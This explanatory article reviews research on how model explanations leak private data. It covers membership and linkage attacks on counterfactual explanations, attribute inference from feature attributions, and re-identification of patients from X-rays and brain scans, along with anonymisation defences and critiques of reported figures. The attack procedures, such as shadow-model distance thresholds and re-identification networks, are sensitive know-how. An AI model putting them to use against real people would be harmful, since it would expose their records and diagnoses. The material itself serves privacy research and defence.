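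| Dataset and prediction | People in groups smaller than 10 | Information loss, CF-K | Pureness, CF-K | Information loss, Mondrian | Pureness, Mondrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 15% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 16% | 90% |
| CMC (contraceptive method) | 54% | 3.8% | 93% | 7% | 69% |
| German (credit) | 100% | 21% | 98.5% | 60% | 90.5% |
| Heart (heart disease) | 80% | 2.8% | 100% | 53% | 100% |
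| Hospital (costs) | 37% | 3.4% | 91% | 26% | 64% |
| Informs (income) | 100% | 10% | 85% | 36% | 72% |

The second column shows how many people share their quasi-identifiers with fewer than nine others. Most people in the Adult data share theirs with at least nine, so CF-K seldom has to change anything. In the German data nobody does, and the average explanation loses a fifth of its precision.

CF-K loses less information than Mondrian on every dataset, because many training records never serve as a counterfactual and so need no blurring. Unlike a method that anonymises the dataset beforehand, it can also check the model's decisions while it widens a record. On the Informs data, however, about one in seven of the combinations that an explanation covers would get the unfavourable prediction, and the customer cannot tell which. Pureness on the Heart data is perfect because the quasi-identifiers,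 age and sex, hardly affect the model's prediction.

When pureness is 100%, a vaguer explanation may even be more useful. In an example from Goethals and colleagues, a person learns that a job as a teacher or a nurse would have secured the loan. That gives them two options instead of the one an exact record would have shown.

Minority groups lost more information to the protection in five of the six datasets, and the gap tended to widen as k increased. The exception was the Hospital data, where the minority was men. Each comparison was between the rarest and most common categories of one sensitive attribute, such as sex, race or religion. Fewer people share a minority member's quasi-identifiers, so CF-K has to search more widely to find ten who fit. Pureness did not differ between the groups. Shokri and colleagues found that minorities face a similar choice between privacy and good explanations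 when a service shows influential records.

CF-K took 4 to 32 seconds on average on a laptop, which Goethals and colleagues consider fast enough for most applications. Vo, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations*, say it requires an extremely large amount of computation in practice. Both descriptions can be fair, depending on the application. A loan applicant can wait half a minute for an explanation, but a customs office that handles 9.5 declarations a second needs explanations much faster.

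Vo and colleagues instead sort ages, incomes and other numbers into bands, then generate counterfactuals from the bands. More people fit a band than an exact number, so the results are harder to link to anyone. The method also quickly produces several alternatives for a customer. They report that it had the lowest re-identification risk among the methods they compared. But unlike CF-K, it does not guarantee that each counterfactual fits a minimum number of people, so an unusual combination of bands may still fit only one person.

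### How often a counterfactual equals a training record

The linkage attack depends on the customer receiving a real record. To count how often this happens, Babaei and colleagues generated counterfactuals with four methods and looked for identical records in the training data. This was part of their membership inference study, which the next section covers.

Their version of NICE copies values step by step. DiCE is designed to offer customers several different counterfactuals. One version of it searches the training data and returns a real record, and another adjusts the customer's values by following the model's gradients. The fourth method, SCFE, also follows gradients. The Compas dataset contains records of criminal defendants and is used to predict reoffending. ACS Income is a newer, larger dataset related to Adult, and Heloc contains records of applicants for credit secured on their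 homes.

| Average number of identical training records per counterfactual | Compas | Adult | ACS Income | Heloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE | 3.02 | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| DiCE, real records | 3.45 | 1.22 | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| DiCE, gradients | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCFE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Features per record* | *8* | *9* | *10* | *23* |

The 3.02 for NICE on Compas may be one of the less serious results in the table, although it looks like the most alarming. If three defendants have identical records, an attacker who sees that record cannot tell whose it is. Because the three match on every field, including age, sex and any other quasi-identifier, the record is 3-anonymous even without CF-K. Such matches are common with only eight features. But the three defendants also share their private values, so if nobody else in the data has the same quasi-identifiers, an attacker learns those values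 for all three without having to tell them apart.

A counterfactual that matches exactly one person's record is more dangerous than one that matches many, but the average number of matches doesn't show how often this happens. An average of 0.76 could mean that three quarters of the counterfactuals each match one person, or that a tenth of them each match seven or eight. The standard deviation helps distinguish these cases. On ACS Income, NICE has a mean of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.32, almost exactly what would result if every counterfactual matched either one person or nobody. So about one in ten copies a record that only one person has. On Compas the standard deviation is 4.85, which means that some counterfactuals match a large number of people while many match few or none. ACS Income has the lower average, but its matches identify individuals much more precisely.

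The real-record version of DiCE returns only records from the training data, so each counterfactual has at least one match. On ACS Income, the average is 1.01 matches per counterfactual, so about 99 in 100 of the records it shows must belong to a single person. On Adult, where the average is 1.22, at least 78 in 100 do. The average of 0.81 on Heloc should be impossible for this method, which suggests that the count missed some copies there, perhaps because of rounding.

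These matches cover every field, including private ones. An attacker who knows only someone's age, sex and city may find several candidates even when the full record is unique in the data. The figures therefore measure how often a service reveals one person's record, and the number of successful identifications would be lower.

NICE almost never reproduces a record on Heloc, probably because it would have to copy nearly all 23 values from the nearest neighbour, and the decision usually changes long before that. The gradient methods almost never do so on any dataset, which makes them an obvious alternative for a bank worried about linkage. However, SCFE treats every feature as a number, even a category such as marital status, and on Heloc it found no valid counterfactual for about 8% of customers, whereas NICE always found one. Generated counterfactuals can still reveal who was in the training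 data.

### Guessing private attributes from feature attributions

A bank could give Lisa feature attributions instead of anyone's record. An attacker who obtains these scores has to guess Lisa's private attributes from them, whereas a native counterfactual would reveal Fiona's exactly.

Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, tested such guesses. Their attacker has data on other people whose race and sex are known, obtains attributions for them, trains a classifier to predict race and sex from the scores, and applies it to the attributions of new people. The tests covered four attribution methods and four datasets, on income, reoffending, law students and credit cards. The researchers measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of the target group that the attack finds and has a maximum of 1.

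They compared the results with an earlier attack that used only the model's predictions. Averaged over the datasets, and for attributions over the four methods as well, the scores are:

| Average F1 score | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses race and sex: from attributions | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Model uses race and sex: from predictions | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Model never sees race or sex: from attributions | 0.83 | 0.77 |
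| Model never sees race or sex: from predictions | 0.83 | 0.79 |

Duddu and Boutet conclude that explanations reveal more to an attacker than predictions do, and Oksuz and colleagues repeat this in their survey. The figures support this conclusion only for models that use race and sex as inputs. When the developer has removed both, which Duddu and Boutet call the more practical case, attributions help an attacker no more than predictions do.

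The F1 score also overstates the success of an attacker who gives nearly everyone the same answer. If 70% of people belong to the larger group, assigning everyone to it scores 0.82. On the credit-card data, with race and sex removed, the attack scored 0.79 to 0.81 for race. It found more than 90% of the target group, but only about 70% of the people it assigned to that group belonged there, which is roughly what assigning nearly everyone to the group would produce.

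A bank that removes race from its model therefore reveals little more about race by publishing attributions, at least in these tests. Removing a column protects only that field of Fiona's record, because a native counterfactual still shows all the others.

### Other customers' data under European law

The February 2025 ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union on the refused Austrian phone contract (C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*) also applies to native counterfactuals. As the Munich lawyer Thomas Helbing points out in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the rights of third parties do not entirely release a company from its duty to explain. The company must refer protected data to the authority or a court, so a bank that explains refusals with native counterfactuals would have to submit Fiona's record for review before Lisa sees it. This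 is hardly practical for a service that answers within seconds. A generated counterfactual could give Lisa the kind of information that the Court considers suitable without copying anyone's file. The duty to refer data also arises only if the company itself believes that the explanation contains protected data, so a bank that thinks it has made Fiona's record anonymous by deleting her name would see no reason to involve the authority.

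## Generated counterfactuals and the membership of training data

A bank that generates its counterfactuals no longer shows Fiona's file to Lisa. But the model behind the generated record may still have been trained on Fiona's file, and an attacker who already has her details can try to find out whether it was. The attacker submits her details as a new application, gets a refusal and a counterfactual, and measures the distance between the counterfactual and the application.

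### Distance as a sign of membership

Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2023) used this distance in a membership attack in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*. In this field, "recourse" means advice that tells a refused person how to get a better decision.

Training adjusts a model until it gets most of its training records right, which tends to push the decision boundary away from those records. A refused customer from the training data should therefore need a larger change to be accepted than a similar customer whom the model has never seen. If c(x, x′) is the distance from the customer's record x to the counterfactual x′, the simplest attack uses one threshold τ for everyone:

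x is a member if c(x, x′) ≥ τ

A single threshold is crude, because some people are far from approval for reasons unrelated to membership. An applicant with no income needs a large change whether or not the bank trained on their file. A better attack compares how likely the distance would be in each case:

Λ = Pr[c(x, x′) | x in the training data] / Pr[c(x, x′) | x not in the training data]

To estimate the top half of this ratio, the attacker would have to train a fresh set of models for every candidate, with that candidate in the data. This takes too long, so Pawelczyk and colleagues estimate only the bottom half:

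1. Train several shadow models, which imitate the bank's model, on other people's data.
2. Submit x to each shadow model and measure the distance to its counterfactual.
3. Take the logarithms of these distances and compute their mean μ and standard deviation σ.
4. For a false positive rate of 1%, label x a member if the bank's own distance is greater than exp(μ + 2.33σ).

Suppose four shadow models would accept a man if he earned €3,000, €4,000, €4,000 and €5,000 more, respectively. The formula then gives a threshold of about €6,000. If he would need to earn €9,000 more for the bank's model to accept him, the attacker concludes that the bank trained the model on his file.

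The attacker needs only one counterfactual per person, without the model's confidence score or the person's true outcome, such as whether they repaid the loan. But the attacker must also have the person's full record, thousands of similar records for the shadow models, and knowledge of how the bank trains its model and generates counterfactuals. The attack covers only people whom the model refuses, since nobody else gets a counterfactual.

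### Results on three datasets

Pawelczyk and colleagues gave the model's owner 5,000 records from each dataset and the attacker another 5,000. Adult and Heloc are the income and home-loan data described earlier, and Diabetes is the hospital readmission data that Shokri and colleagues used. They tested three ways of generating counterfactuals. SCFE follows the model's gradients, Growing Spheres samples random points in a widening region around the customer, and CCHVAE uses a generative model, a neural network trained to produce realistic records.

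The table gives the AUC of the shadow-model attack and, in brackets, the share of members it found at a 1% false positive rate. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5 and find 1% of members.

| | SCFE | Growing Spheres | CCHVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.499 (1.6%) | 0.510 (1.0%) | 0.507 (1.3%) |
| Diabetes | 0.505 (1.1%) | 0.505 (1.6%) | no counterfactuals found |
| Heloc | 0.583 (1.4%) | 0.503 (3.7%) | 0.679 (5.1%) |

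On Adult and Diabetes, the attack performs about as well as guessing with every method. It succeeds most clearly on Heloc with CCHVAE, where it finds 5.13% of members.

Pawelczyk and colleagues describe their results as "substantial privacy leakage", partly because the attack found more than 1% of members in seven of the eight settings. In one of those seven, Diabetes with SCFE, it found 1.13%. With at most 5,000 members in the test, that figure would typically vary by 0.14 points or more by chance, so it is not evidence of a leak. They also report that the attack on Heloc with CCHVAE beat guessing by 413%, meaning it found about five members in a hundred instead of one.

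The models were also badly overfitted, meaning they did much better on their training records than on new ones. The Heloc model was right about 100% of its training records and 67% of new ones. The Diabetes model scored 91% and 53%, yet the attack failed on it, so a large accuracy gap isn't enough for the attack to work.

A gap that large allows a much simpler attack. Hamdache and colleagues describe a common baseline that labels a record a member whenever the model predicts its outcome correctly. On Heloc, this would correctly identify all the members and 33% of the non-members, for a balanced accuracy of about 67%. The best counterfactual attack on Heloc reached 64%. On Diabetes, the baseline would score about 69%, compared with 51% for the counterfactual attack, and on Adult 58%, compared with 52%. These comparisons are rough because the models' accuracy figures cover everyone, while the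 counterfactual attack only covers people who were refused. The baseline also requires the true outcome and labels most non-members as members, so it is useless to an attacker who must avoid false positives. But if an attacker knows whether someone repaid a loan, the bank's refusal alone may reveal more about membership on average than the counterfactual does.

Data with more features could be more exposed. In tests on artificial data, Pawelczyk and colleagues trained logistic regression models on 5,000 records with between 100 and 7,000 features, and the distances for members and outsiders differed more as the number of features grew. Using a larger neural network made the shadow-model attack much stronger on data with 150 features, but not on data with 50. The three real datasets have between 13 and 42 features. The claim that the attack beats methods based on the model's error also rests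 on the artificial data.

### Why closeness can also give members away

The attackers got their best result, on Heloc with CCHVAE, only by reversing their rule and labeling people as members when the counterfactual was unusually close.

CCHVAE trains its generative model on the data. To explain a refusal, it compresses the customer's record into a few numbers, searches nearby for numbers that decode into an accepted record, and returns that record. Generative models tend to produce records that are closer to their training data than to other people's data. A member's counterfactual may therefore be close to the member's record, even though the decision boundary has moved away from it. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that the generative model's effect on this distance sometimes outweighs the boundary's.

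The reversal explains only part of the success. The single-threshold attack had an AUC of 0.487 on the same counterfactuals, so reversing it would give 0.513. The rise to 0.679 must come mostly from the shadow models, which are used to estimate the expected distance for each person.

An attacker who doesn't know how the bank generates its counterfactuals would not know which way to apply the rule. The XposedMIA attack solves this by using records whose membership is known to choose both the direction of the rule and the threshold. Hamdache and colleagues tested it on counterfactuals from SCFE, Growing Spheres and NICE, and on two methods that explain image classifiers. The 0.95 success rate mentioned earlier is the best result across all these methods and LIME.

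### What an accusation is worth

For the 5.13% result, the formula for precision from the first section gives the following figures at a 1% false positive rate:

| Share of candidates who are members | Members accused, per 10,000 candidates | Outsiders accused | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 257 | 50 | 84% |
| 10% | 51 | 90 | 36% |
| 1% | 5 | 99 | 5% |

An accusation multiplies the odds that someone is a member by about five (5.13% divided by 1%). To reach the 95% certainty threshold that Jebreel and colleagues set, the attacker would have to be 79% sure before running the attack. A relative with strong suspicions might be that sure, but someone searching a whole town would not be.

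The attack is even less useful for ruling people out. If half the candidates are members, someone it does not flag as a member still has a 49% chance of being one.

Lists of influential training records are far more revealing, since the self-explanation test finds many more members with almost no false accusations.

### Inferring membership from a pile of old explanations

All these attacks query the bank's system about the target. The attack by Babaei and colleagues instead needs only counterfactuals that the bank sent to other people, so limits on queries do not stop it.

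They treat the collection as synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones, and combine six existing attacks on such data. The simplest measures how close the target's record lies to the released counterfactuals, on the assumption that a generator produces records near the ones it learned from. Another, DOMIAS, corrects for the fact that ordinary people have many near neighbours in any dataset. It divides the density of counterfactuals around the target by the density of real people there:

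score(x) = density of counterfactuals near x / density of the population near x

The attacker needs a reference sample to estimate the population's density, and here that sample is up to 500 people from outside the training data. The combined attack averages the scores of the individual attacks or takes a majority vote.

The attack worked best with 500 to 1,000 counterfactuals on the small datasets, Compas and Heloc, and with 5,000 to 10,000 on Adult and ACS Income, so a few leaked letters would not be enough. The attacker also needs the target's full record.

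The table compares its AUC with that of the shadow-model distance attack, which Babaei and colleagues ran as a baseline.

| AUC: no-access attack / distance attack | Compas | Heloc | Adult | ACS Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE | 0.615 / 0.496 | 0.515 / 0.482 | 0.514 / 0.497 | 0.511 / 0.506 |
| DiCE, real records | 0.624 / 0.495 | 0.534 / 0.481 | 0.509 / 0.495 | 0.510 / 0.497 |
| DiCE, gradients | 0.602 / 0.652 | 0.491 / 0.471 | 0.512 / 0.490 | 0.505 / 0.504 |
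| SCFE | 0.694 / 0.572 | 0.495 / 0.472 | 0.513 / 0.487 | 0.513 / 0.496 |

On Adult and ACS Income, the no-access attack scores about 0.51 with every method. Each test had about 500 members and 500 non-members, and each figure is an average of five runs, so chance alone would typically move it by about 0.008, and most of these results are hard to distinguish from guessing. Babaei and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is only slightly better than a random guess in some settings, and warn that a failed attack does not prove that the data are safe.

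They explain the successes by arguing that realistic counterfactuals leak more because they resemble the training data. The attack's highest AUC, 0.694, is for SCFE on Compas, even though SCFE reproduced no training records in the counts of exact matches described earlier. They nonetheless describe the attack as close to guessing on both gradient methods, SCFE and DiCE with gradients. The 26% improvement they highlight in their conclusion is the rise from 0.495 to 0.624 on Compas, and 0.495 is no better than guessing.

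Some of the success on Compas may come from how the test was built. To avoid ambiguous cases, Babaei and colleagues removed every outsider whose record was identical to a training record, so the remaining outsiders all have profiles that don't occur in the training data. Because Compas has only eight features and many people share a profile, these profiles are probably unusual, while the members include people with common profiles. An attack could then separate the two groups by guessing that anyone with a common profile is a member, even if the counterfactuals contained no information about the training data.

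The results of the simplest attack, which measures only closeness, fit this explanation. Its AUC with SCFE is 0.70 on Compas and 0.55 on Adult, where duplicates are more common, but 0.51 on Heloc and 0.49 on ACS Income, where they are rare. Researchers could check this by repeating the test with counterfactuals from a model trained on different people. If the AUC on Compas stayed near 0.69, the counterfactuals would not be the cause.

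AUC also understates one of the more worrying results. When DiCE returned real records on Heloc, the combined attack's AUC was only 0.534, but the simplest attack alone found about 15% of members at a 1% false positive rate. A target whose record is among the returned records has a distance of zero to it. Combining the six attacks diluted this signal, and the combined attack found only 4.7% of members.

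### A distance attack that scores below chance

In 12 of the 16 settings, the distance baseline has an AUC below 0.5. Small shortfalls could be due to chance, but all four results on Heloc are between 0.47 and 0.48. An AUC below 0.5 can mean that members and non-members really do differ, but in the opposite direction from the one the attack assumes.

An error in the published instructions could cause this. In their text, Pawelczyk and colleagues give a rule that labels distant records as members. Their step-by-step algorithm does the opposite, printing "non-member" for a distance above the threshold, and so does the algorithm in Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel's 2022 preprint. The printed labels are therefore a mistake, because the published version's description of the reversal for CCHVAE says that the normal algorithm labels a record a member if its distance is *above* the threshold. The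 published results for SCFE and Growing Spheres also use the rule in the text.

Babaei and colleagues repeat the swapped labels in their description of the baseline, but their program may not have made the same mistake. Their public code could settle the question. This matters because they conclude that the no-access attack is stronger in nearly all settings. If the program did swap the labels on Heloc, correcting them would raise the baseline's AUC to between 0.518 and 0.529, and the baseline would beat the no-access attack with three of the four methods. But the same correction on Compas would turn the baseline's two good results, 0.652 and 0.572, into 0.348 and 0.428, so swapped labels can't be the whole explanation. With or without the correction, the baseline is weak on every dataset except Compas.

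### Adding counterfactuals to an attack on predictions

A bank usually releases counterfactuals together with predictions, so it matters how much the counterfactuals add to the leakage from predictions alone. In *Explanations Leak*, Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) ran a membership attack with and without counterfactuals. Their attacker trains shadow models, for which membership is known, and then trains a classifier to recognise members from the shadow models' outputs. In one version, the classifier also receives counterfactuals made with NICE.

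With counterfactuals, the attack's accuracy rose from 58% to 77% on a dataset of brainwave (EEG) readings used to predict whether someone's eyes are open. Oksuz and colleagues cite this result as evidence that counterfactuals can increase leakage. However, precision rose only from 70% to 71%, so the records that the attack labeled as training data were hardly more likely to be training data.

The other figures make even the rise in accuracy hard to interpret. Recall should be the share of members found, but reported recall equals accuracy in every EEG result, as it always does when software averages recall over members and outsiders in proportion to their numbers. Ezzeddine and colleagues report a recall of 71% in one setting, but elsewhere they report that only 9% of members escaped detection, which would mean the attack found 91%. When the model was trained with strong differential privacy,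 accuracy without counterfactuals fell to 26%. If the test had equal numbers of members and outsiders, an attacker could reverse those answers and be right 74% of the time, so the test probably contained far more of one group.

The paper does not state what proportion of the test records were members. The target model was trained on 45% of the data, and another 10% was held back for validation. If those two parts formed the test set, 82% of the test records were members. An attacker who called every record a member would be right 82% of the time, more often than the attack with counterfactuals. Random answers would give an averaged precision of about 70%, close to the reported figure. The counterfactuals may simply have made the attack answer "member" more often, but the paper does not give the false positive rate that would show whether they did. It also leaves out the distance attack, on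 the grounds that the result depends too much on the choice of counterfactual method and on how features are scaled.

### Comparing counterfactuals with other explanations

*On the antagonism of explainability and privacy* (Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks on several kinds of explanation, using census income and heart disease data. The experiments cover SHAP (a popular form of feature attribution), DiCE, explanations that show the most similar training records, and several kinds of plot. The abstract also lists LIME among the methods covered, but the experiments do not include it.

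Their attack on SHAP was highly accurate in every test, but it needs more than the scores a customer would normally receive. The service must also publish a chart for each feature that plots every training record's value against the SHAP score of that value. The attacker obtains the target's scores and looks for a matching point in each chart. The result is therefore weak evidence about the risk at a bank that gives customers only their own scores.

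Another attack recovers whole records from plots that draw one line per training record. Each plot covers one feature, such as age, and each line shows how one person's prediction would change if that feature were different. The line passes through the person's actual prediction at their actual value. If the attacker can tell which lines belong to the same person, the one height that all of those lines share is the person's prediction, and the attacker can read the person's age, blood pressure and other values off the plots at that height. This often worked for neural networks, whose predictions are nearly unique to each person, but it failed for decision trees, which gave every record a prediction of exactly 0 or 1.

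Müssener and colleagues ran DiCE in the setting that returns real training records, so their result does not apply to generated counterfactuals. The attacker submits the target's record, receives counterfactuals from the other side of the decision boundary, and submits each of those in turn. If the target's own record comes back, the target was in the training data. Accuracy was above 60% in every test, comparable to that of the attack on Heloc with CCHVAE. Because the researchers had removed duplicates, an outsider's record could never come back, so no outsiders were wrongly identified as members. With equal numbers of members and outsiders, an accuracy of 60% therefore means that the attack found 20% of members. The distance attack found at most 5% of members and wrongly identified 1% of outsiders as members. DiCE can also generate its counterfactuals, so a bank that uses it can prevent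 this attack by changing one setting.

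## Medical images shown to doctors as similar cases

Hospitals have more reason to show real records than banks, which can give useful advice using a generated customer record instead. If a diagnostic model predicts that a patient may have fluid around the lungs, it can support the finding with X-rays of earlier patients who had the same condition, which a radiologist can then compare. *Content-Based Medical Image Retrieval and Intelligent Interactive Visual Browser for Medical Education* points out that radiologists train by reading many images, so similar images may suit them better than a probability. The US Food and Drug Administration has already cleared some retrieval systems.

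### How a system finds similar cases

An encoder, usually a neural network, turns each scan in the archive into a feature vector, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. When a new scan q arrives, the system computes its vector f(q) and measures the distance to the vector of every stored scan x:

distance = ‖f(q) − f(x)‖

It then shows the doctor the scans with the smallest distances, which are the new scan's nearest neighbours.

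The encoder's training determines which images count as similar. Most systems look for the most similar image overall, and Silva, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) warn in *Computer-aided diagnosis through medical image retrieval in radiology* that this may not be the image with the most similar disease and severity. Two scans can count as similar because the patients have similar ribcages.

People other than the treating doctor may also see the retrieved images. *Mind the gap*, a review of image retrieval in radiology, also lists teaching and finding research cases as uses of the technology. Earlier cases are helpful because the hospital knows how they turned out, so the image often comes with a diagnosis.

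### Recognising a patient without a name

Hospitals usually remove the patient's name from the file and cover any writing on the image. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature* that the anatomy left in a chest X-ray can identify a patient much like a fingerprint. They used ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. Its publisher had replaced the names with numbers and put black boxes over personal details.

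They trained a siamese network, which passes two images through identical copies of an encoder and scores how likely it is that both show the same person. They used 400,000 pairs of images from the same patient and 400,000 from different patients. The network achieved an AUC of 0.994 on 100,000 pairs from new patients, recognising 93% of the matching pairs and wrongly matching 1.8% of the others. Diseases that developed between the two images made almost no difference to the results. Another version of the network recognised 97% of pairs taken less than a year apart and 86% of those taken twelve years apart.

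At a false positive rate of 1.8%, an attacker who compared one X-ray with all 112,120 images would get about 2,000 false matches alongside the three or four real ones. Packhäuser and colleagues therefore trained a second network for searching, which ranks images by similarity. In a collection of 25,596 X-rays, the top-ranked image belonged to the right patient 99.6% of the time. Without retraining, the figure was 94% on CheXpert, a collection from another hospital, and 88% on a mixed set of COVID-19 images. A score of 99.6% is possible only if nearly every patient had another X-ray in the collection. The search returns a top-ranked image even for someone who isn't in the archive, so an attacker who doesn't know whether a person is in it may get a stranger's X-ray.

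The attacker also needs an X-ray of a known person, perhaps from a stolen CD or a leak at an insurer. They could then use an exemplar on a teaching slide to learn that person's diagnosis. In *Cross-modal linkage risk in clinical vision-language models*, Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2026) describe a related risk from models trained on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. These models can preserve the link between an image and its report, even where a hospital deliberately keeps the two separate.

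### When the retrieval system does the matching

Newer studies suggest that an attacker may not need to train a recogniser. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) tested five public encoders that had not been trained to identify people. For each brain scan, the researchers looked for the other scan in the dataset with the nearest feature vector. With the most revealing encoder, that scan came from the same person more than 90% of the time in a dataset of 150 people, and up to 99% of the time in one of 69 people.

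If someone submits a named patient's scan to a system that retrieves similar cases for doctors, it may return that patient's own earlier scan, with the diagnosis. This attack resembles testing whether a training record appears among the influential records for its own prediction, except that the attacker can use a different scan from the one in the archive. A hospital can exclude a patient's own images from the results if it knows whose scan was submitted, but not if the scan has no name or a false one.

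The risk varies with the encoder and the type of image. *Towards All-in-One Medical Image Re-Identification* (Tian, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports that CLIP, a general-purpose image encoder, ranked the right patient first for 33% of chest X-rays and 41% of retinal photographs. The paper's own model, trained to recognise patients across several kinds of scan, reached 97% and 86%.

Some high scores may also come from near-duplicate images. Engelmann and colleagues raised this objection in a comment on an earlier study of retinal and chest images. Bajar and colleagues reply that their scans come from separate sessions, weeks or years apart. But the smaller dataset has up to 12 scans per person from at most nine visits, so some scans must come from the same visit. The result above 90% is better evidence because it comes from a dataset whose follow-up scans span several years.

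### Hiding the patient and keeping the disease

One proposed remedy is to alter the example image before anyone sees it. *Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis* (Montenegro, Silva and Cardoso, 2021) says the altered image must be understandable to a person, must not reveal the patient's identity, and must keep the signs of disease that made it a useful comparison.

They tested three existing methods on photographs of the iris from 115 patients, some with glaucoma. Blurring softens the whole image. K-Same-Select averages the eyes of several patients with the same condition. PPRL-VGAN, a generative network, redraws the eye so that a recogniser identifies it as another patient's. They then used two classifiers trained on the unaltered images to try to identify the patient and detect glaucoma.

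| | Original patient identified | Other patient identified | Glaucoma accuracy | Glaucoma F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90% | – | 93% | 0.88 |
| Strongest blur | 19% | – | 76% | 0.33 |
| Average of 12 patients | 1% | 15% | 77% | 0.33 |
| PPRL-VGAN, random identity | 0.5% | 75% | 79% | 0.62 |

Only 24% of the photographs show glaucoma, so a classifier that never detected it would be right about 76% of the time. The strongest blur and the 12-patient average therefore destroyed most of the evidence of glaucoma. PPRL-VGAN kept more of that evidence, but it hid one patient's identity by exposing another patient's.

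Montenegro and Cardoso (2023), in *Anonymizing medical case-based explanations through disentanglement*, avoid borrowing a real patient's identity. Their method tries to separate, or disentangle, the features that show who the patient is from those that show the disease:

1. An encoder turns the image into three vectors, for identity, for medical features and for everything else needed to redraw it.
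2. During training, a recogniser has to tell patients apart from the identity vector, and a classifier has to detect the disease from the medical vector.
3. The system swaps one vector for another patient's, draws the resulting image and encodes it again. Training penalises any change in the two vectors that should have stayed the same.
4. A second generative network learns to invent identity vectors that look realistic but are far from those of real patients.
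5. To anonymise an exemplar, the system replaces its identity vector with an invented one and redraws the image.

The penalty in step 3, for a swap of vector i, is

(Eᵢ(target) − Eᵢ(new))² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Eⱼ(original) − Eⱼ(new))²

where E stands for the encoder's vectors and the target is the patient who supplied the replacement. The first term checks that the swap worked, and the second that it changed nothing else.

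For chest X-rays, the disease was pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The test also included irises and celebrity faces, with smiling in place of a disease.

| | Original person identified: before | After | Disease or smile classified correctly: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 77% | 11% | 82% | 78% |
| Irises | 82% | 0.6% | 90% | 90% |
| Faces | 93% | 15% | 94% | 92% |

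The chest result is about the best this recogniser could measure. It matched 14% of unaltered X-rays to a wrong patient, so a match rate of 11% with the right patient is no higher than its rate of false matches. *Disentangled Representation Learning for Privacy-Preserving Case-Based Explanations*, by Montenegro, Silva and Cardoso, describes an earlier disentangling network that left 30% of patients recognisable and preserved less of the evidence of disease.

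Later work uses diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. In *Latent Diffusion Models for Privacy-preserving Medical Case-based Explanations* (2024), Campos, Petrychenko and colleagues report generating chest X-rays that are realistic, anonymous and still useful as explanations. However, *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* reports that some diffusion models produce copies of the scans they were trained on. A hospital would therefore have to compare each generated image with the whole training set, as well as with images of the patient it was meant to replace.

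### A stronger recogniser

All these privacy figures depend on the recogniser. The one in Montenegro and Cardoso's chest test appears to be the same network that guided the system's training. If so, the system was tested against the recogniser it had been trained to evade. That recogniser was also far from the best available. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 77% after training on 6,000 images, and 66% after training on only 3,000. In the ChestX-ray14 study, increasing the number of training pairs from 100,000 to 800,000 raised the AUC from 0.86 to 0.99.

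Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning-based Anonymization of Chest Radiographs*, trained another method, PriCheXy-Net, to distort the anatomy in X-rays slightly, so that a recogniser fails to identify the patient while a disease classifier still works. They then retrained the recogniser on the distorted images, which is a fairer test than using one that has never seen them. Paul, Shovo and Sidibé (2026), in *LAPIS*, tested PriCheXy-Net again with three newly trained recognisers and reported the result from the most successful one.

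| Recogniser's AUC | 2022 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered X-rays | 0.818 | 0.974 |
| After PriCheXy-Net | 0.577 | 0.826 |

The 2026 recogniser did about as well on the disguised images as the 2022 one had done on the originals. A stronger recogniser explains the higher 2026 figure better than a difference in task, which is the explanation Paul and colleagues give. They say the task differed because they matched a disguised image to another X-ray of the same patient rather than to its own source, but the 2022 test also used two different X-rays of each patient. The 2022 recogniser had learned from only 10,000 pairs, which is why it did much worse on unaltered images than the same team's earlier network. A gentler disguise could account for part of the gap, but even the gentlest setting in 2022 gave an AUC of only 0.747.

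An attacker can also identify more patients without better recognition software by anonymising the reference images too. Another research group proposed a "digital mask" that replaces a patient's face with a computer-generated 3D model for eye examinations, and reported that face recognition identified only 0.5% of masked patients. Meeus, Jain and de Montjoye (2023), in *Concerns about using a digital mask to safeguard patient privacy*, masked the photographs in the reference database as well, so that the software compared masks with masks, and it identified 52% of 555 people. They used a similar masking program because the original was not fully available. Anyone who can run a hospital's anonymiser on named scans could use the same method.

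*LAPIS* describes a newer anonymiser that replaces the identity part of an X-ray's encoding with a mixture from two other patients. It reduced the AUC to 0.791, the lowest in the 2026 comparison. At that level, the recogniser would still match a disguised X-ray to the right patient over a stranger about four times in five. The protection from methods with formal guarantees does not depend on the recogniser, but the one tested in 2022, which pixelates the image and adds noise, reduced disease classification to roughly the level of guessing.

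### Whether the altered image is still evidence

An altered exemplar may also mislead the doctor. The system chose the original scan because its vector was close to the new patient's, but the doctor sees a different image. A hospital could encode the altered image and check that it is still among the nearest neighbours. If it is not, the altered image no longer explains the system's choice.

The usual test of medical content only checks whether a classifier still detects the disease. Montenegro and colleagues recognised in 2021 that this is not enough, because patients with the same disease can have different symptoms, and an image can keep its label while losing the particular signs that made it a good comparison. A radiologist who compares the size and position of a shadow in two X-rays needs those details to be real. Montenegro and Cardoso found that changing the identity in a chest X-ray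 changes the shape of the torso. They also suspect that training a network to produce realistic images can make it add features that were not in the original.

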